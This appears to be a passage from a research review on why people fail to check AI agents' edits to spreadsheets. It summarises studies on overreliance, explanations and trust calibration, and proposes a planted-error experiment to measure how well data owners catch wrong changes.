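Their task is fairly close to editing a table, since participants changed existing information entry by entry. But a participant who had read a stranger's list for a few minutes was less likely than the secretary to notice an error that the tool had missed.

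One older experiment suggests why people don't check AI changes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* reports that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced overreliance with cognitive forcing, which means interface features that push people to think about a decision instead of just accepting the AI's answer. Participants preferred less demanding systems but performed worse with them. A company that chose its design by user preference could therefore end up with the less safe one.

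Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people overrely on AI when checking its answers seems to take more effort than it is worth. People accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation makes checking easy. This resembles the rule that a check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents outweighs the effort it takes, except that people act on their own guesses about both. On this account, shortening the secretary's comparison should help more than adding detail. In both experiments, though, people made decisions with AI advice, which is a different task from checking edits to a table.

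Later research partly supports these findings. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. They list displays of the AI's uncertainty and several common kinds of explanation among those that had no effect. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) warns that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance, so people would reject more wrong changes but keep fewer correct ones.

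This evidence doesn't cover data owners well. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices at the task, and 45% of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The secretary is a novice with AI and databases but knows the club's members better than anyone else does.

### Whether seeing more helps people find errors

People can understand a display and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI. The AI combined an assessment based on photos with one based on the car's specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group received explanations in ordinary language.

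The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two assessments agreed or conflicted. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct. People who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more anyway, and seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions.

The explanations similarly made people more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct. People's decisions still became more accurate, probably because most of the advice was right, as with the more accepting user in the table of 20 changes.

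Something similar could happen at the club. The AI might write, in both a summary of its edit and a longer account of each step, that it matched the households correctly. The secretary could take the agreement as confirmation, although the same model wrote both.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means. For a table, that would mean saying little about addresses that match and a lot about those that don't.

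Judging the price of an unfamiliar car differs from checking one's own data because the participants couldn't look up the right answer, whereas the secretary can compare 1067 with the old address. This difference may matter a great deal, since Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation.

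*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look for evidence. Still, it is a reason to show the secretary the old and new values, not just an explanation of why the AI changed them.

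Users of PISTA, the Excel add-in that pauses at each step, explained the agent's work in more detail than users of a plain agent, but they detected only slightly more issues. This is only weak evidence that people who understand more also find more errors.

### Whether people act on their doubts

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for researchers who use AI to work with scientific papers. It breaks the AI's answer into separate claims and matches each with claims and evidence in the papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. Few displays show omissions, which the secretary would need to see to find her missing notes.

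The study compared PaperTrail with an interface that linked sentences to their sources, as many commercial products do. Twenty-six people in research roles at NASA used each interface once. They had to improve a text of about 300 words that an AI had written about four papers on Mars exploration. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the AI's wording remained, on a scale where 1 means the participant changed nothing.

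| Average | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use and related ratings | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly (p = 0.015), but reliance, meaning how much of the AI's text participants left alone, didn't change significantly (p = 0.313). With source links, participants who trusted the AI more also left more of its text alone (a correlation of 0.57), but this relationship almost disappeared with PaperTrail (0.06).

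One reason was time pressure. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the software was slow, and over half of the participants mentioned the time limit. One said they relied on the AI more because of it. The secretary would face similar pressure if she found a list of doubtful households an hour before the post office closed.

The reliance score measures how much people changed, not whether they changed the right things. If a fifth of the AI's text were wrong and a careful editor replaced exactly that fifth, her score would be about 0.8, which looks like more reliance than the average participant showed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so PaperTrail may have helped people choose better edits without making more of them, or it may have had no effect on the edits.

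The study's task also differs greatly from editing one's own data. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the papers well, so the participants had none of an owner's knowledge. They were editing prose, where correcting an error means writing a better sentence. The secretary can often correct a table by restoring an old value, which takes much less effort.

When errors are easy to see, people adjust how much they use an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The rules made it sensible to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

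Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, the chance would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Its value fell by 20 cents between the first group and the last, but bids fell by only 6 cents, so trust had low resolution in Lee and See's terms. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could. People who dislike risk would also have bid less.

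Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. If that also holds for tables, an obvious mistake, such as a missing column, may not make the secretary much more suspicious than a subtle one would.

The study showed participants each result and then the percentage of failures, so they didn't have to find any errors themselves. It tests only what people do once they know how often an AI fails. A lower bid also means less use of the AI in general, and doesn't show that people could pick out the wrong changes in a particular edit and keep the rest, as the secretary has to do.

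### The participant who checked less

One participant in the PISTA study trusted the tool more than the plain agent and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work. The participant called this an important advantage of using such a tool at work.

Skipping the final check may have been reasonable. Someone who has followed every step has already done some of the checking, so fewer errors should remain. In Lijo's example, a full check that finds every error is worth its cost only if more than 4.5% of documents contain an error. Suppose that 10% of a spreadsheet agent's edits are wrong, that the same costs apply, and that the user catches 60% of the errors while following the steps. Errors then remain in 4% of edits, which is below 4.5%, so she can sensibly skip the final check.

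Users' greater trust in PISTA may also have come from a false sense of safety. If 10% of edits are wrong and following the steps catches only 20% of those errors, 8% of edits are still wrong at the end, and the final check is worth making. The user might feel just as reassured as if the steps caught more of them. PISTA's users completed about the same share of their tasks as users of the plain agent, so better results don't explain why they trusted it more.

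Other participants' comments fit either reading. One wasn't worried about PISTA's changes "because it let me verify each step", which could mean that the participant verified the steps or only that they could have. Another checked the work by hand and trusted PISTA more while doing so. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But well-calibrated trust would also have to fall when the agent did badly, and the paper doesn't report whether people trusted it less in sessions with more errors.

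Whether checking less is safe depends on what the user stops checking. If software has rejoined the split addresses and compared all 500 with the originals, a secretary can stop reading them. But if she also stops looking for missing fields because the addresses were correct, she is trusting something she has no evidence about.

### An experiment with planted errors

PaperTrail, Semantic Commit and PISTA all changed what people could see, but none reports how many correct changes people kept and how many wrong ones they rejected. To measure this for tables, researchers would have to know exactly which changes are wrong, which they can ensure by planting the errors themselves.

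*Kale* compared a prototype spreadsheet with an ordinary one, identified specific risks in each task beforehand, and recorded what happened when each participant reached one. It left participants out of a risk's error rate if an earlier mistake kept them from reaching that risk. A study of AI edits should likewise separate people who saw a planted error and accepted it from people who ran out of time before they reached it.

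In a suitable experiment, each participant would bring their own table, such as a contact list or a club's membership records. Software would reorganise a copy of it and deliberately drop a field, damage a few values and link some records wrongly. To plant errors that only the owner can recognise, the researchers could ask questions a week earlier, such as which people on the list live together. The experiment would also need plenty of correct changes, because otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

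An experiment could compare three groups. The first would receive only the AI's written summary. The second would also receive a comparison of the old and new tables, with exceptions listed first. The third would receive the summary and a display that looks equally thorough but contains little evidence, such as highlighting on every changed cell. If trust rose as much in the third group as in the second, the display's appearance would probably be the cause.

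Within each group, some participants would get an edit with few errors and others an edit with many. This follows a test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, in which researchers measure trust, change how well the AI performs, and measure trust again. If the comparison leads to justified trust, people who see it should trust the worse edit much less than the better one, and the difference should be smaller among people who see only the summary.

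The two rates would show what kind of effect the comparison had.

| Correct changes kept | Wrong changes rejected | Likely effect of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | More | People find more errors |
| More | Fewer | People accept more of everything |
| Fewer | More | People are more suspicious of everything |
| About the same | About the same | Any change in trust has no effect on decisions |

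A study of whether seeing the changes leads to justified trust should give participants something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust an AI with a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because nothing bad can happen to them if the AI gets it wrong. Researchers could pay participants a bonus for each correct change they keep and each wrong one they reject. The researchers shouldn't announce that the AI's edit contains errors, since people who expect errors look harder, but they would have to reveal every error before anybody used the table.

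Such a study would need far more people than most of the studies above. Suppose 40% of people reject a planted error without the comparison and 60% do with it. Researchers would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with one error per person and the usual significance threshold. PISTA's main test had 16 participants, PaperTrail's had 26 and Semantic Commit's had 12. Testing whether the comparison makes trust depend more on the quality of the edit would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

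A single session also can't show whether people stop checking as they get used to the display. To test this, the researchers could give the same participants nine correct edits over several weeks and put an error in the tenth. Participants who had begun to skip the comparison might miss an error they would have caught on the first day.
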